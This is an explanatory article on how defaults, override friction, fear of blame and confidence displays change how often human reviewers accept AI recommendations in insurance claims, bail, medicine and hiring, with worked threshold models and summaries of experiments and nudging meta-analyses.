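# How Defaults, Friction and Confidence Displays Change Whether Reviewers Approve AI Recommendations

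## What approval probability means when a person reviews an AI recommendation

Approval probability is the chance that a person accepts a computer system's recommendation, given the case and the way the screen presents it. Insurers, courts, hospitals and lenders all use software that proposes decisions for a human reviewer to accept or reject before they take effect. The practice predates modern AI. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) dates algorithms that assess a defendant's risk before trial to at least the 1970s. Human review is also spreading as a legal safeguard, and *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a wave of American state legislation that requires it when public agencies use AI. How much protection it gives depends on how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations, which can change with the screen layout even when the cases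 stay the same.

### The parts of a review screen

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system that handles Australian insurance claims for food that spoils during power cuts. Separate software agents check that the policy covers the loss, that there was bad weather at the relevant time and that the claim shows no sign of fraud. Another agent calculates the payout, and a final one summarises the results for a claims employee, who decides whether to pay. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to the employee's decision.

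In an invented example, a customer wants A$250 for a spoiled freezer. The top of the employee's screen shows "Recommended decision: refuse", a red "high risk" label and the words "confidence 80%". Below these, a large Accept button is already selected, so the employee can accept the recommendation by pressing Enter. A smaller Reject button opens a form that requires a written reason and sends a copy to a supervisor.

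The red label is based on a prediction, which is the system's estimate of what is true or what will happen. Here, the system estimates an 80% chance that the claim is invalid. The label is a risk band, a category covering a range of scores between chosen cutoffs, so a claim at 71% and a claim at 95% might both show red. The confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. Risk and confidence are easy to confuse on this screen because both are 80%. If the system had estimated a 10% chance that the claim was invalid and classed it as valid, the risk would have been low and the confidence 90%.

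"Refuse" is the recommendation, the action the system proposes. The selected Accept button is the default, the option that is already selected or takes effect unless the reviewer changes it. The reject form adds an override cost, the extra effort, delay or exposure to blame that a reviewer bears for departing from the recommendation. The effort of filling in the form is friction, and the copy to the supervisor exposes the reviewer to blame.

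### Predictions, recommendations, defaults and binding rules

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, an economic study of bail decisions, arranges decision systems along a spectrum according to how much they rely on an algorithm. In terms of the insurance claim, it looks like this:

| Step on the spectrum | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| 1. No algorithmic information | The employee reads the file and decides |
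| 2. Predictions only | The employee also sees "80% chance that the claim is invalid" |
| 3. Predictions and recommendations | The employee also sees "refuse" |
| 4. Algorithm-based rules decide | The system pays or refuses with no reviewer |

Step 4 is a binding rule, and it is already used at scale. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025.

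Much research compares the ends of this spectrum, or compares step 1 with whatever mixture of predictions and recommendations an agency happened to introduce. Albright isolates the move from step 2 to step 3, and finds that adding a recommendation to existing predictions changed bail decisions in Kentucky. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 35 trauma care providers simulated cases of injured children and a limited time to decide on blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The providers worked without AI support, with a display of AI-organised information, or with that information plus a recommendation, which corresponds roughly to steps 1, 2 and 3. They made more correct decisions with information and recommendations than with no support, but there was no significant difference between information alone and information plus recommendations. With only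 35 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Defaults have no separate place on the spectrum because they can exist at any step where a person decides. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment on default judgments, which are court rulings against people who never answered a lawsuit. Participants had ten minutes per case to check whether each of 12 cases met a list of legal requirements. When time ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. This default applied both to the group that saw AI recommendations and to the group that saw none. It could also contradict the AI, because the website marked an unfinished requirement as satisfied even if the AI had flagged it.

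In practice, a recommendation can work like a default or a binding rule. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models judges and doctors who treat a recommendation as a default action even though no option is preselected, and who are personally worse off if they depart from it. If reviewers accept every recommendation whatever the file contains, a step 3 system produces the same decisions as a step 4 system, but with a person's name attached. For this reason, Spatola warns policymakers against confusing "human presence with human judgment."

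### How one prediction supports many recommendations

Albright calls a recommendation the result of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". Someone has to decide how high a risk must be before the system recommends refusal, and they can't decide this from the data alone because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the predicted chance that a claim is invalid, *R* the cost of refusing a valid claim and *P* the cost of paying an invalid one. Paying carries an expected cost of *p* × *P*, since it is a mistake only if the claim is invalid. Refusing carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*. The two are equal at

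*p*\* = *R* / (*R* + *P*),

which is the cut-off that McLaughlin and Spiess derive for a decision-maker who wants to minimise expected loss. Above it, refusing is cheaper.

Suppose a claim has a 40% chance of being invalid. An insurer that worries about losing honest customers might set *R* at 300 and *P* at 100. Its cut-off is then 75%, so its system recommends payment. A second insurer, more worried about fraud, might reverse the two costs. Its cut-off is then 25%, so its system recommends refusal. Both insurers could use the same predictive model, and neither has made a prediction error.

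The cut-off also determines how many people get a favourable result. Albright contrasts bail with programmes that rank homeless people by need and hand out a fixed number of homes in that order, so the ranking affects only who gets one. Judges have no such fixed number. They choose how often to set bail as well as whom to set it for, and claims departments are closer to judges in this respect.

### Approving a refusal

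Approval means accepting the system's recommendation, whatever it is, and an override is any decision that departs from it. Neither term describes the outcome for the person concerned, so a favourable outcome for them is called a grant. On the invented screen, the system recommends refusing a customer A$250, so a reviewer who presses Accept has approved even though the customer gets nothing. Filling in the reject form and paying her would be both an override and a grant.

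Approving an AI recommendation can mean refusing an applicant, whereas in everyday usage a bank "approves" a loan by granting it. A report that approvals have risen by five points is therefore easy to misread. It could mean more payments or more refusals, depending on what the system recommended. Whether the system recommends granting or refusing also affects which mistakes are discovered. McKay points out that in lending and bail, a decision-maker's mistake shows only after the lenient choice, when a borrower fails to repay or a defendant misses court. Nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so a reviewer who wrongly accepts recommended refusals can look faultless for years. Allianz treats the two outcomes differently in its Australian system, passing potential rejections to experienced claims handlers.

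Approval probability depends on both the case and how it is presented. A single reviewer either approves a claim for payment or does not, so the probability can be estimated only from many reviewers or many similar claims. Researchers can measure a display's effect by showing the same claims with different displays and comparing the shares approved. Many claims will get the same decision regardless of the display. For example, almost any reviewer would reject a claim with an obviously forged receipt under almost any layout. The display changes decisions in marginal cases, such as a claim whose receipt has a smudged date.

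### Automation bias and anchoring

The large research literature on automation bias covers wrong approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a mistaken recommendation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers errors of commission, where the reviewer follows bad advice, such as refusing a sound claim because the system recommended refusal, and errors of omission, where the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

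*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines appropriate reliance as using the system's output when it is accurate and disregarding it when it is not. Accepting advice is not in itself a bias, and a reviewer who rejects good recommendations also fails, by relying on the system too little.

A wrong approval does not prove automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. To address this, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in the same 20 tissue images twice, first unaided and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI estimate on display. The researchers counted the cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for DNA sequencing, the AI's estimate was on the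 wrong side, and the expert's second estimate was also on the wrong side. Such reversals made up about 7% of all the AI-aided estimates. Because that total includes images on which the AI was right, the share of bad advice that overturned a correct judgement must have been higher than 7%. Some of the reversals may be noise, however, since an expert who estimates the same image twice will sometimes cross the threshold without any AI influence.

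Anchoring is the pull of a first number or suggestion on a later judgement. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a claims handler would have valued a loss at A$200, sees a proposed A$300 and settles on A$250, the weight is 50/100, or 0.5, because the handler moved A$50 of the A$100 towards the proposal. A weight of 0 means the advice made no difference, and 1 means the handler fully adopted it. Counting overrides would miss the advice's influence here, because it would record only that the handler rejected the recommended sum.

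Rosbach and colleagues found that the pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and gave it more weight under time pressure than without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring bias, but also note that giving half the weight to well-meant, independent advice is generally rational, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way towards advice. A weight near one half is therefore weak evidence of error on its own. The reversals, in which experts changed a right answer to a wrong one, are better evidence.

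### Why the overall approval rate says little

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. A reviewer approves 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The employer then changes the screen so that Accept is selected by default, and the approval rates rise to 98% and 92%.

| Outcome | Before | Accept pre-selected |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved | 855 | 882 |
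| Wrong recommendations approved (wrong approvals) | 80 | 92 |
| Right recommendations overridden (mistaken overrides) | 45 | 18 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 20 | 8 |
| All approvals | 935 | 974 |

The approval rate rises from 93.5% to 97.4%, but we can learn almost nothing about the quality of the decisions from that change alone. A different reviewer could reach 935 approvals by accepting all 900 right recommendations and only 35 wrong ones. If the system deteriorated until only 700 of its 1,000 recommendations were right, the original reviewer would approve 905 of them by accepting the same shares of right and wrong recommendations as before. The approval rate would fall by three points, while the number of wrong recommendations approved would triple from 80 to 240.

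Counting all errors together is not much better. The total falls from 125 to 110 after the change, even though the reviewer has only become readier to accept recommendations and is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The pre-selected button cut both mistaken overrides (from 45 to 18) and justified overrides (from 20 to 8) by 60%. A reviewer who accepted everything unread would make even fewer errors, 100 in total.

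In a laboratory experiment with 290 people, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a design built around recommendations with one built around testing hypotheses. Performance was identical, but a signal detection analysis, which separates the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to give a particular answer, showed that the recommendation design lowered the amount of evidence participants required and changed the distribution of their errors. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

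The pre-selected button adds 12 wrong approvals and removes 27 mistaken overrides, so it is an improvement only if a wrong approval costs less than 2.25 times (27/12) as much as a mistaken override. The insurer puts the cost of refusing a valid claim at 300 and of paying an invalid one at 100. If the 1,000 recommendations are all refusals, the extra wrong approvals cost it 3,600 and the avoided overrides save 2,700, for a net loss of 900. If they are all payments, the extra wrong approvals cost 1,200 and the avoided overrides save 8,100, for a net saving of 6,900.

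## Why a recommendation changes the reviewer's choice: belief, effort and blame

An employee who sees "refuse" beside the A$250 freezer claim might follow the recommendation for three reasons. The first is belief, since the employee may think the system has found something suspicious in the file. The second is effort, because rejecting the recommendation means filling in a form. The third is blame. If the employee pays the claim and it turns out to be fraudulent, the supervisor has a record that the employee ignored a warning. An employee who wrongly refuses an honest customer can blame the system.

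The remedy depends on why employees approve recommendations. If they approve because the system is persuasive, a more accurate system will lead to better decisions. If they approve to avoid the form, the insurer can shorten it. If they approve because they are afraid of the supervisor, a shorter form won't help much.

### The approval threshold

Let *p* now stand for the employee's belief that the recommendation is right, after reading the file and seeing the screen. Let *A* be the loss from a wrong approval, *O* the loss from a mistaken override and *k* the override cost, all in the same units. Approving carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*. Overriding carries an expected loss of *pO* + *k*, because the employee pays *k* whether or not the override is right. The employee therefore approves when

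(1 − *p*)*A* ≤ *pO* + *k*,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ (*A* − *k*) / (*A* + *O*).

When *k* is zero and the system recommends refusal, this cut-off equals *R* / (*R* + *P*), because wrongly approving the recommendation means refusing a valid claim and wrongly overriding it means paying an invalid one.

The table sets *O* at 10 throughout. Its last column assumes that the employee's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

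| Situation | *A* | *k* | Threshold | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding costs nothing | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Overriding requires a form and a report to the supervisor | 10 | 4 | 0.30 | 70% |
| The employee can also blame the system for a wrong approval | 6 | 4 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

In the last row, *A* falls to 6 only in the employee's mind. The customer and the insurer still lose 10 from each wrong approval.

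In all three situations, the employee approves every recommendation with a *p* above 0.50 and overrides every one below 0.125, so only the decisions in between change. If the employee's beliefs are well calibrated, most of these recommendations are wrong. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the form and report add 200 approvals, of which about 120 are wrong. The chance to blame the system adds another 175, of which about 138 are wrong. The share of wrong approvals is higher in the second group because each fall in the threshold adds recommendations that the employee had stronger reasons to reject.

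The size of these effects depends heavily on the assumption that beliefs are spread evenly. Suppose instead that 90% of claims are clear-cut, with *p* below 0.1 or above 0.9, and that the rest are spread evenly in between. The same form and report would change only 2.5% of decisions instead of 20%. Higher stakes also shrink the effect of effort. If each kind of mistake cost 1,000 instead of 10, an override cost of 4 would move the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.498. Effort should therefore have the most influence on small decisions, or on large ones whose consequences the reviewer doesn't feel.

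### How far advice moves beliefs

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured the effect of belief almost in isolation. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. The researchers paid a bonus that depended on accuracy, so participants gained nothing by agreeing with the AI. If anything, effort discouraged them from following the recommendation, because keeping their original answer took none.

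Across 60,252 pairs of answers, participants moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the AI's answer. They hardly moved when it confirmed something they already believed strongly. When it contradicted a mild belief, they moved about 8 points, enough to take someone from 45% to 53%, across a 50% threshold. They moved most when it contradicted a strong belief. Participants who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 31.8% after seeing the AI's answer of "over 21".

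A reviewer with a belief of 31.8% would override if overriding required no form or report. Those requirements lower the threshold to 30%, so the same reviewer would approve. Advice too weak to change a decision by itself can therefore change it when overriding also takes extra work. But 31.8% is an average, and individual participants changed their beliefs by very different amounts.

Kovach and colleagues also told half the participants how accurate the AI was and how its developers had trained it. This made little difference to how far people moved.

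### Blame for overriding and cover for approving

*Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability in healthcare, argues that following a machine's recommendation appears to be the legally safer choice for a clinician. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that only some recommendations are legally safer to follow.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's treatment recommendation and the patient comes to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The patient in the story has ovarian cancer, and the AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy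 or an unusual one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who accepted it an average of 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. The German doctors' ratings were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the American averages were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A doctor who rejects unusual advice is giving the usual treatment, which also offers some protection from blame. Fear of blame should therefore push reviewers most strongly towards recommendations that match normal practice, because overriding those means going against both the AI and the profession.

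Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. A more careful review can reduce the blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a study in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who dismissed an AI warning and missed a brain bleed. Of these jurors, 75% found fault if the radiologist had looked at the scan once, but only 53% if the radiologist had looked twice. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with an AI than for disagreeing with one, and that telling jurors the AI's error rate made them more lenient.

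Following an AI's recommendation only partly shields a reviewer from blame. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked participants to divide responsibility between an adviser and the person who had followed the advice, on a scale where 50 meant equal shares. AI advisers received about 35 and human advisers about 38, so participants assigned most of the responsibility to the person who decided. They held people who had followed a human less responsible than people who had followed an AI, but did not punish them less.

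Reviewers may still feel protected from blame. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI, participants who had a real choice saw responsibility as shared among themselves, the AI and its developer. A reviewer who thinks this way has a lower felt *A*, even if a court would later disagree. But all of these experiments record opinions about responsibility, and none shows how much those opinions change what reviewers approve.

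### Why decision-makers respond too strongly

McLaughlin and Spiess build a model in which blame arrives only when an override goes wrong. A judge chooses between jailing a defendant, which is safe, and releasing them, which is risky. The judge and the algorithm's designer agree on how bad each mistake is. The judge also suffers a personal loss, however, for releasing someone against a recommendation to jail if that person then commits a crime or misses court. If we call the personal loss *B* and set *k* at zero, the approval threshold becomes

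*A* / (*A* + *O* + *B*).

With *A*, *O* and *B* all at 10, it falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

The recommendation now gives the judge relevant information about the defendant, but it also makes one kind of mistake more painful, which should not affect the decision. *B* makes the judge respond to the recommendation more than the information justifies, and jail some people whom the hearing gave good reason to release. The judge then makes less use of information that only the judge has, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. If *B* is large and the algorithm has much less information than the judge, giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none.

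McLaughlin and Spiess offer two explanations for *B*. One is institutional pressure. A bad outcome attracts audits and lawsuits, and a reviewer who ignored a recommendation will find it harder to defend the decision. In bail decisions, mistakes come to light only after a release, so McLaughlin and Spiess expect judges to find it harder to override a recommendation to jail than a recommendation to release.

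The other explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If the judge treats the recommended action as the reference point, a mistaken override feels like a loss and a correct one like a gain. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, *B* equals *O*, even if nobody audits the decision.

### Why withholding a recommendation can help

The designer can reduce the harm by recommending jail less often, or by adding a neutral "don't know" option. McLaughlin and Spiess also show that hiding some risk scores can help, even though it removes information.

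To illustrate their argument, suppose a defendant's chance of misconduct is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. The algorithm has access to one and the judge to the other, and wrongly releasing a defendant is as bad as wrongly detaining one. The judge should release the defendant when the two numbers add up to 1 or less.

Suppose the algorithm's number is 0.55 and the judge can work it out from the score on the screen. The judge should release any defendant for whom the judge's own number is 0.45 or below. But a judge who reads the score as a recommendation to jail, and whose *B* equals the loss from an ordinary mistake, releases only those at about 0.12 or below. If the judge's numbers are spread evenly, the judge wrongly jails a third of these defendants.

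Now suppose the system hides all scores close to the middle. The judge assumes that a hidden score is 0.50, feels no pressure to jail and releases anyone at 0.50 or below. This is a mistake for only 5% of these defendants.

When the algorithm's score is 0.90, hiding it is a bad idea. A judge who sees the score jails everyone, including the 10% who should go free, while one who doesn't see it and assumes 0.50 releases 40% who should stay in jail. Hiding the score therefore helps only where the algorithm has little to add, and only if the reviewer feels a *B* and understands what a missing score means.

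### Designing recommendations around the response

McLaughlin and Spiess's later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), makes no assumption about why people follow advice. It assumes only that a recommendation never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, so a person either complies with it or ignores it. A wrong recommendation does no harm if the reviewer ignores it, so the designer can choose the recommendations that work best in the cases where people comply.

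They tested this idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant made 25 decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew the role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right. Participants knew that every engineering applicant was good.

At least half of all applicants with one personality type were good, but fewer than half of those outside engineering were. A "predictive" algorithm, designed to be as accurate as possible on its own, recommended hiring applicants of this type. A "complementary" algorithm recommended against hiring them, because participants were expected to override it for engineers. Two other versions withheld recommendations for some other personality types.

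| Design | Correct decisions | Decisions that departed from the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 69.5% | n/a |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, some withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, some withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Participants went against the complementary algorithm's advice more often than the predictive algorithm's, and they made better decisions with it. A company that chose between the two by how often staff accepted the advice would have picked the worse one. Withholding advice improved decisions with the predictive algorithm but had no detectable benefit with the complementary one.

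The game does not test the theory about blame, because nobody penalised participants for overriding. It was unusually easy to design for, since the researchers knew exactly what the participants knew. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and in that group most differences between designs were too noisy to detect.

### How to tell belief, effort and blame apart

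Belief changes *p*, while effort and blame change the threshold. A researcher can distinguish the two effects by asking reviewers for a probability as well as a decision. If a new display raises approvals among reviewers who state the same probability as before, it has lowered their threshold. If it raises their stated probabilities, it has changed their beliefs. Reviewers may adjust the stated probability to justify a decision they have already made, so it is better to ask for the probability first.

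Effort and blame are easier to tell apart when the reviewer is certain that the recommendation is wrong. If the override cost *k* is larger than *A*, the threshold is below zero and the reviewer approves anyway. For example, an employee might knowingly let through an A$2 error to avoid twenty minutes of paperwork. Fear of blame for a bad outcome wouldn't explain this, because a reviewer who is certain expects the override to turn out well. The test is imperfect, because a supervisor who counts overrides can give reviewers a reason to avoid even correct ones.

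The employer can also vary effort and blame separately. Shortening the form while still sending the supervisor a copy changes only the effort, while keeping the form but removing the employee's name changes only the blame. Economists have used the tips that taxi passengers choose to estimate the cost, in money, of departing from suggested options.

Blame should also matter more when mistakes are easy to see. If reviewers rarely override recommendations to jail but readily override recommendations to release, the unequal penalties that McLaughlin and Spiess describe are a likely cause. The same pattern could also arise if the algorithm is better at identifying dangerous defendants than safe ones. Albright's study of Kentucky bail decisions is useful for separating the effects of belief and blame because the underlying predictions stayed the same.

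### Inattention, habit and distrust

The threshold model assumes that the reviewer reads the file and forms a belief about the case. A reviewer who doesn't read it can rely only on the system's general record. If the system is right 90% of the time, *p* is 0.9 for every case, and the reviewer approves everything even when overriding takes no effort. With *A* at 10, the expected loss is 1 per case. If the time and effort of reading a file outweigh that loss for the reviewer, not reading it is rational. Making overrides easier will then change nothing, because the reviewer never finds a reason to override.

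The model also leaves out habit. It treats every case as a new decision, but a reviewer who has just pressed Accept 200 times may press it again without deciding. Kovach and colleagues saw no change in how people responded to advice over 160 rounds, but their experiment typically lasted only 40 minutes, and participants had to make a new judgement in every round.

Distrust pushes reviewers away from a recommendation. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes influential papers in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake relied more on human judgement. It also cites studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations to a computer's for books, films and jokes. The model can represent some distrust as a lower *p*, but it needs a negative *k* to represent a reviewer who believes a recommendation is probably right but resents taking instructions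 from software. Outright defiance was rare in the face experiment, where 98.1% of revisions either moved towards the AI or left the answer unchanged.

### When deference is sensible

A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be making good decisions. In the face experiment, participants were right 61.8% of the time before they saw the AI's advice and 66.2% afterwards. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so most participants would have been right more often if they had always followed its advice.

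Bail judges often make the same mistake with far more at stake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* finds that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. For judges like these, making overrides less attractive could improve decisions by discouraging poorly grounded ones. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for a related exception when a reviewer weighs the two kinds of mistake differently from the designer, because extra pressure to comply can then bring decisions closer to what the designer wants.

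A reviewer can be less accurate than the system and still be useful. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer working alone would get 800. If the reviewer overrides just 20 recommendations and is right about 15 of them, the number of errors falls from 100 to 90. If wrong overrides and wrong approvals are equally harmful, overrides help whenever more than half of them are correct. Whether the reviewer helps therefore depends on who is right more often when the two disagree, not on the reviewer's overall accuracy.

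*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical account of when people should defer to AI, gives human reviewers a similar role. They should be ready to step in when evidence emerges that the AI is mistaken or is working outside its area of competence. For example, a claims employee might learn from a phone call that the customer's power company recorded the wrong address, which the software could not have discovered.

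The remaining 10% of bail judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. They appeared more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. Making it equally hard for every judge to override the algorithm would prevent many bad overrides by the majority, but also some good ones by this minority.

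## Pre-selected options

An employer can also discourage overrides by pre-selecting Accept, so that an employee who disagrees needs one extra click. Many experiments have found that defaults change a large share of decisions, even though the effort of one extra click should barely lower the approval threshold. Researchers still disagree about the size of the effect and the reasons for it.

### Four forms of default in review work

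A pre-selected Accept button is one of several ways to build a default into a review. The table shows how four of them work when an AI recommends refusing an insurance claim.

| Form | On the claims screen | How the refusal goes through | What the employee must do to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked option | Accept is already selected | The employee presses Enter | Select Reject |
| Pre-filled value or draft | The payout box contains "A$0", above a finished refusal letter | The employee presses Send | Notice the problem, work out a better figure or wording and type it |
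| Time limit | The system will refuse the claim at 5 p.m. | Nobody does anything | Open the file and act before 5 p.m. |
| Batch approval | One button approves 40 refusals | The employee clicks once | Check the 40 files and take out each wrong refusal |

A pre-ticked option is the easiest default to override. A draft takes more thought because the employee has to find what is wrong with it before correcting it. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes from speech, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the clinician has to notice that something is missing. Even so, the review reports that checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

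A system with a time limit can settle a claim that nobody has opened. The website in the default-judgment experiment marked requirements as satisfied if they were unfinished when time ran out.

AI writing assistants commonly use batch approval. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes how these tools list many suggested changes and then show a single prompt to apply them all. Users can accept everything with one click, but to accept only some of the changes they have to judge and act on each one.

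The UK government's *Research into potentially harmful online choice architecture* defines defaults more broadly, to include designs that imitate pre-selection or make one option more prominent. By that definition, an employer that stops pre-selecting Accept but leaves it twice the size of Reject is still using a default.

### Endorsement, ease and endowment

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) considers three explanations for the effect of defaults. The first is endorsement, where people take the default as advice from whoever designed the choice. The second is ease, since keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. The third is endowment, where people treat the pre-selected option as something they already have and judge the alternatives by what they would lose. For example, an employee who opens a claim already marked "refuse"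 may feel that paying it gives away A$250 of the company's money.

On an AI review screen, the recommendation is already an endorsement. Pre-selecting Accept may add a second one, because it suggests to reviewers that their employer trusts the system.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results with 73,675 participants and had two coders rate how strongly each study was likely to have triggered endorsement, ease and endowment. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more endorsement or endowment, but ease made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence that ease doesn't matter, because the coders had to judge from descriptions of the studies, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to leave the default. Chile, by contrast, made leaving the default harder when it replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

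### What an effect of 0.68 means

The average effect was *d* = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual values spread. If employees' payouts for similar losses have a standard deviation of A$100, a *d* of 0.68 is a A$68 difference in the average payout.

For yes-or-no choices, the average difference was about 27 percentage points. The same *d* produces a larger or smaller change depending on the starting rate. Under the conversion that Jachimowicz and colleagues used, it would raise the share choosing an option from 50% to 81%, but from 80% only to 98%. If reviewers already approve more than 90% of recommendations, a default can raise that rate only a little.

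The 27 points also come from comparing a default in favour of an option with a default against it, which few employers would do. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons with a neutral screen. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) cites an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, 79% when they had to choose for themselves and 42% when the default was not to donate. Compared with no default, the default in favour added 3 points and the default against took away 37. An employer that adds a pre-selected Accept button to a neutral screen therefore can't assume an effect of 27 points.

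The effect of pre-selecting an option was inconsistent. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive, ten showed no significant effect and two were negative. Effects were larger in consumer choices and appeared smaller in environmental ones, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

### The dispute over publication bias

Average effects can be too high if journals publish striking results and null results go unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Adjusting for the apparently missing studies raised the average effect to *d* = 0.80. They advise caution because such tests can be misleading when results vary this much.

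Defaults are one kind of nudge, a design change that steers people without forbidding anything or offering money. Researchers disagree about how well nudges work. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 400 effects and found an average *d* of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for missing results, and the average fell to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Maier and colleagues consider the evidence for this group inconclusive, but they found evidence against any average effect for nudges that provide information or assistance.

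Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post, objects that the corrected average hides wide variation. The correction assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. If that average is near zero, many nudges must have backfired without anyone publishing the results. The data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. The post also calculates that, in Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges with positive effects have an average *d* of 0.26. Any spread of effects around zero includes positive ones, so this figure offers limited reassurance to an employer who doesn't know whether a new default will help or backfire.

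Government trials also suggest smaller effects. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos assembled 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Because the nudges differ, the 1.4 points are not an estimate for defaults. Neither this figure nor the corrected average can replace the 27 points, but both are reasons to expect a smaller effect.

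### What taxi tips reveal about effort

Card terminals in New York taxis suggested tips of 20%, 25% and 30% and let passengers type another amount. In *Defaults and Decisions*, Kwabena Donkor of Stanford uses 8.6 million of these choices to study why people stay with a suggested option. About 64% of passengers chose one of the three suggested tips.

Donkor (2026), in *Online Appendix to Defaults and Decisions*, sets out the model. Suppose a passenger with a fare *F* thinks that a tip rate *T* is right. Choosing a button with the rate *d* (here a tip rate, not Cohen's *d*) costs the passenger

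*F* × *d* + (*θ*/2) × (*T* − *d*)².

The first term is the money. The second is the deviation cost, the discomfort of tipping less than seems right. It applies only when *d* is below *T*, and *θ* sets its strength. Typing another amount also carries an opt-out cost, the effort of overriding the suggestions, so passengers do it only if the better tip is worth that effort. Donkor's estimates imply an average opt-out cost of about 68 cents.

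A passenger who thinks 15% is the right tip overpays by 25 cents on a $5 fare when pressing the 20% button, and by 75 cents on a $15 fare. Based on Donkor's estimates, this passenger would type in another amount about 32% of the time on the $5 fare and 73% of the time on the $15 fare.

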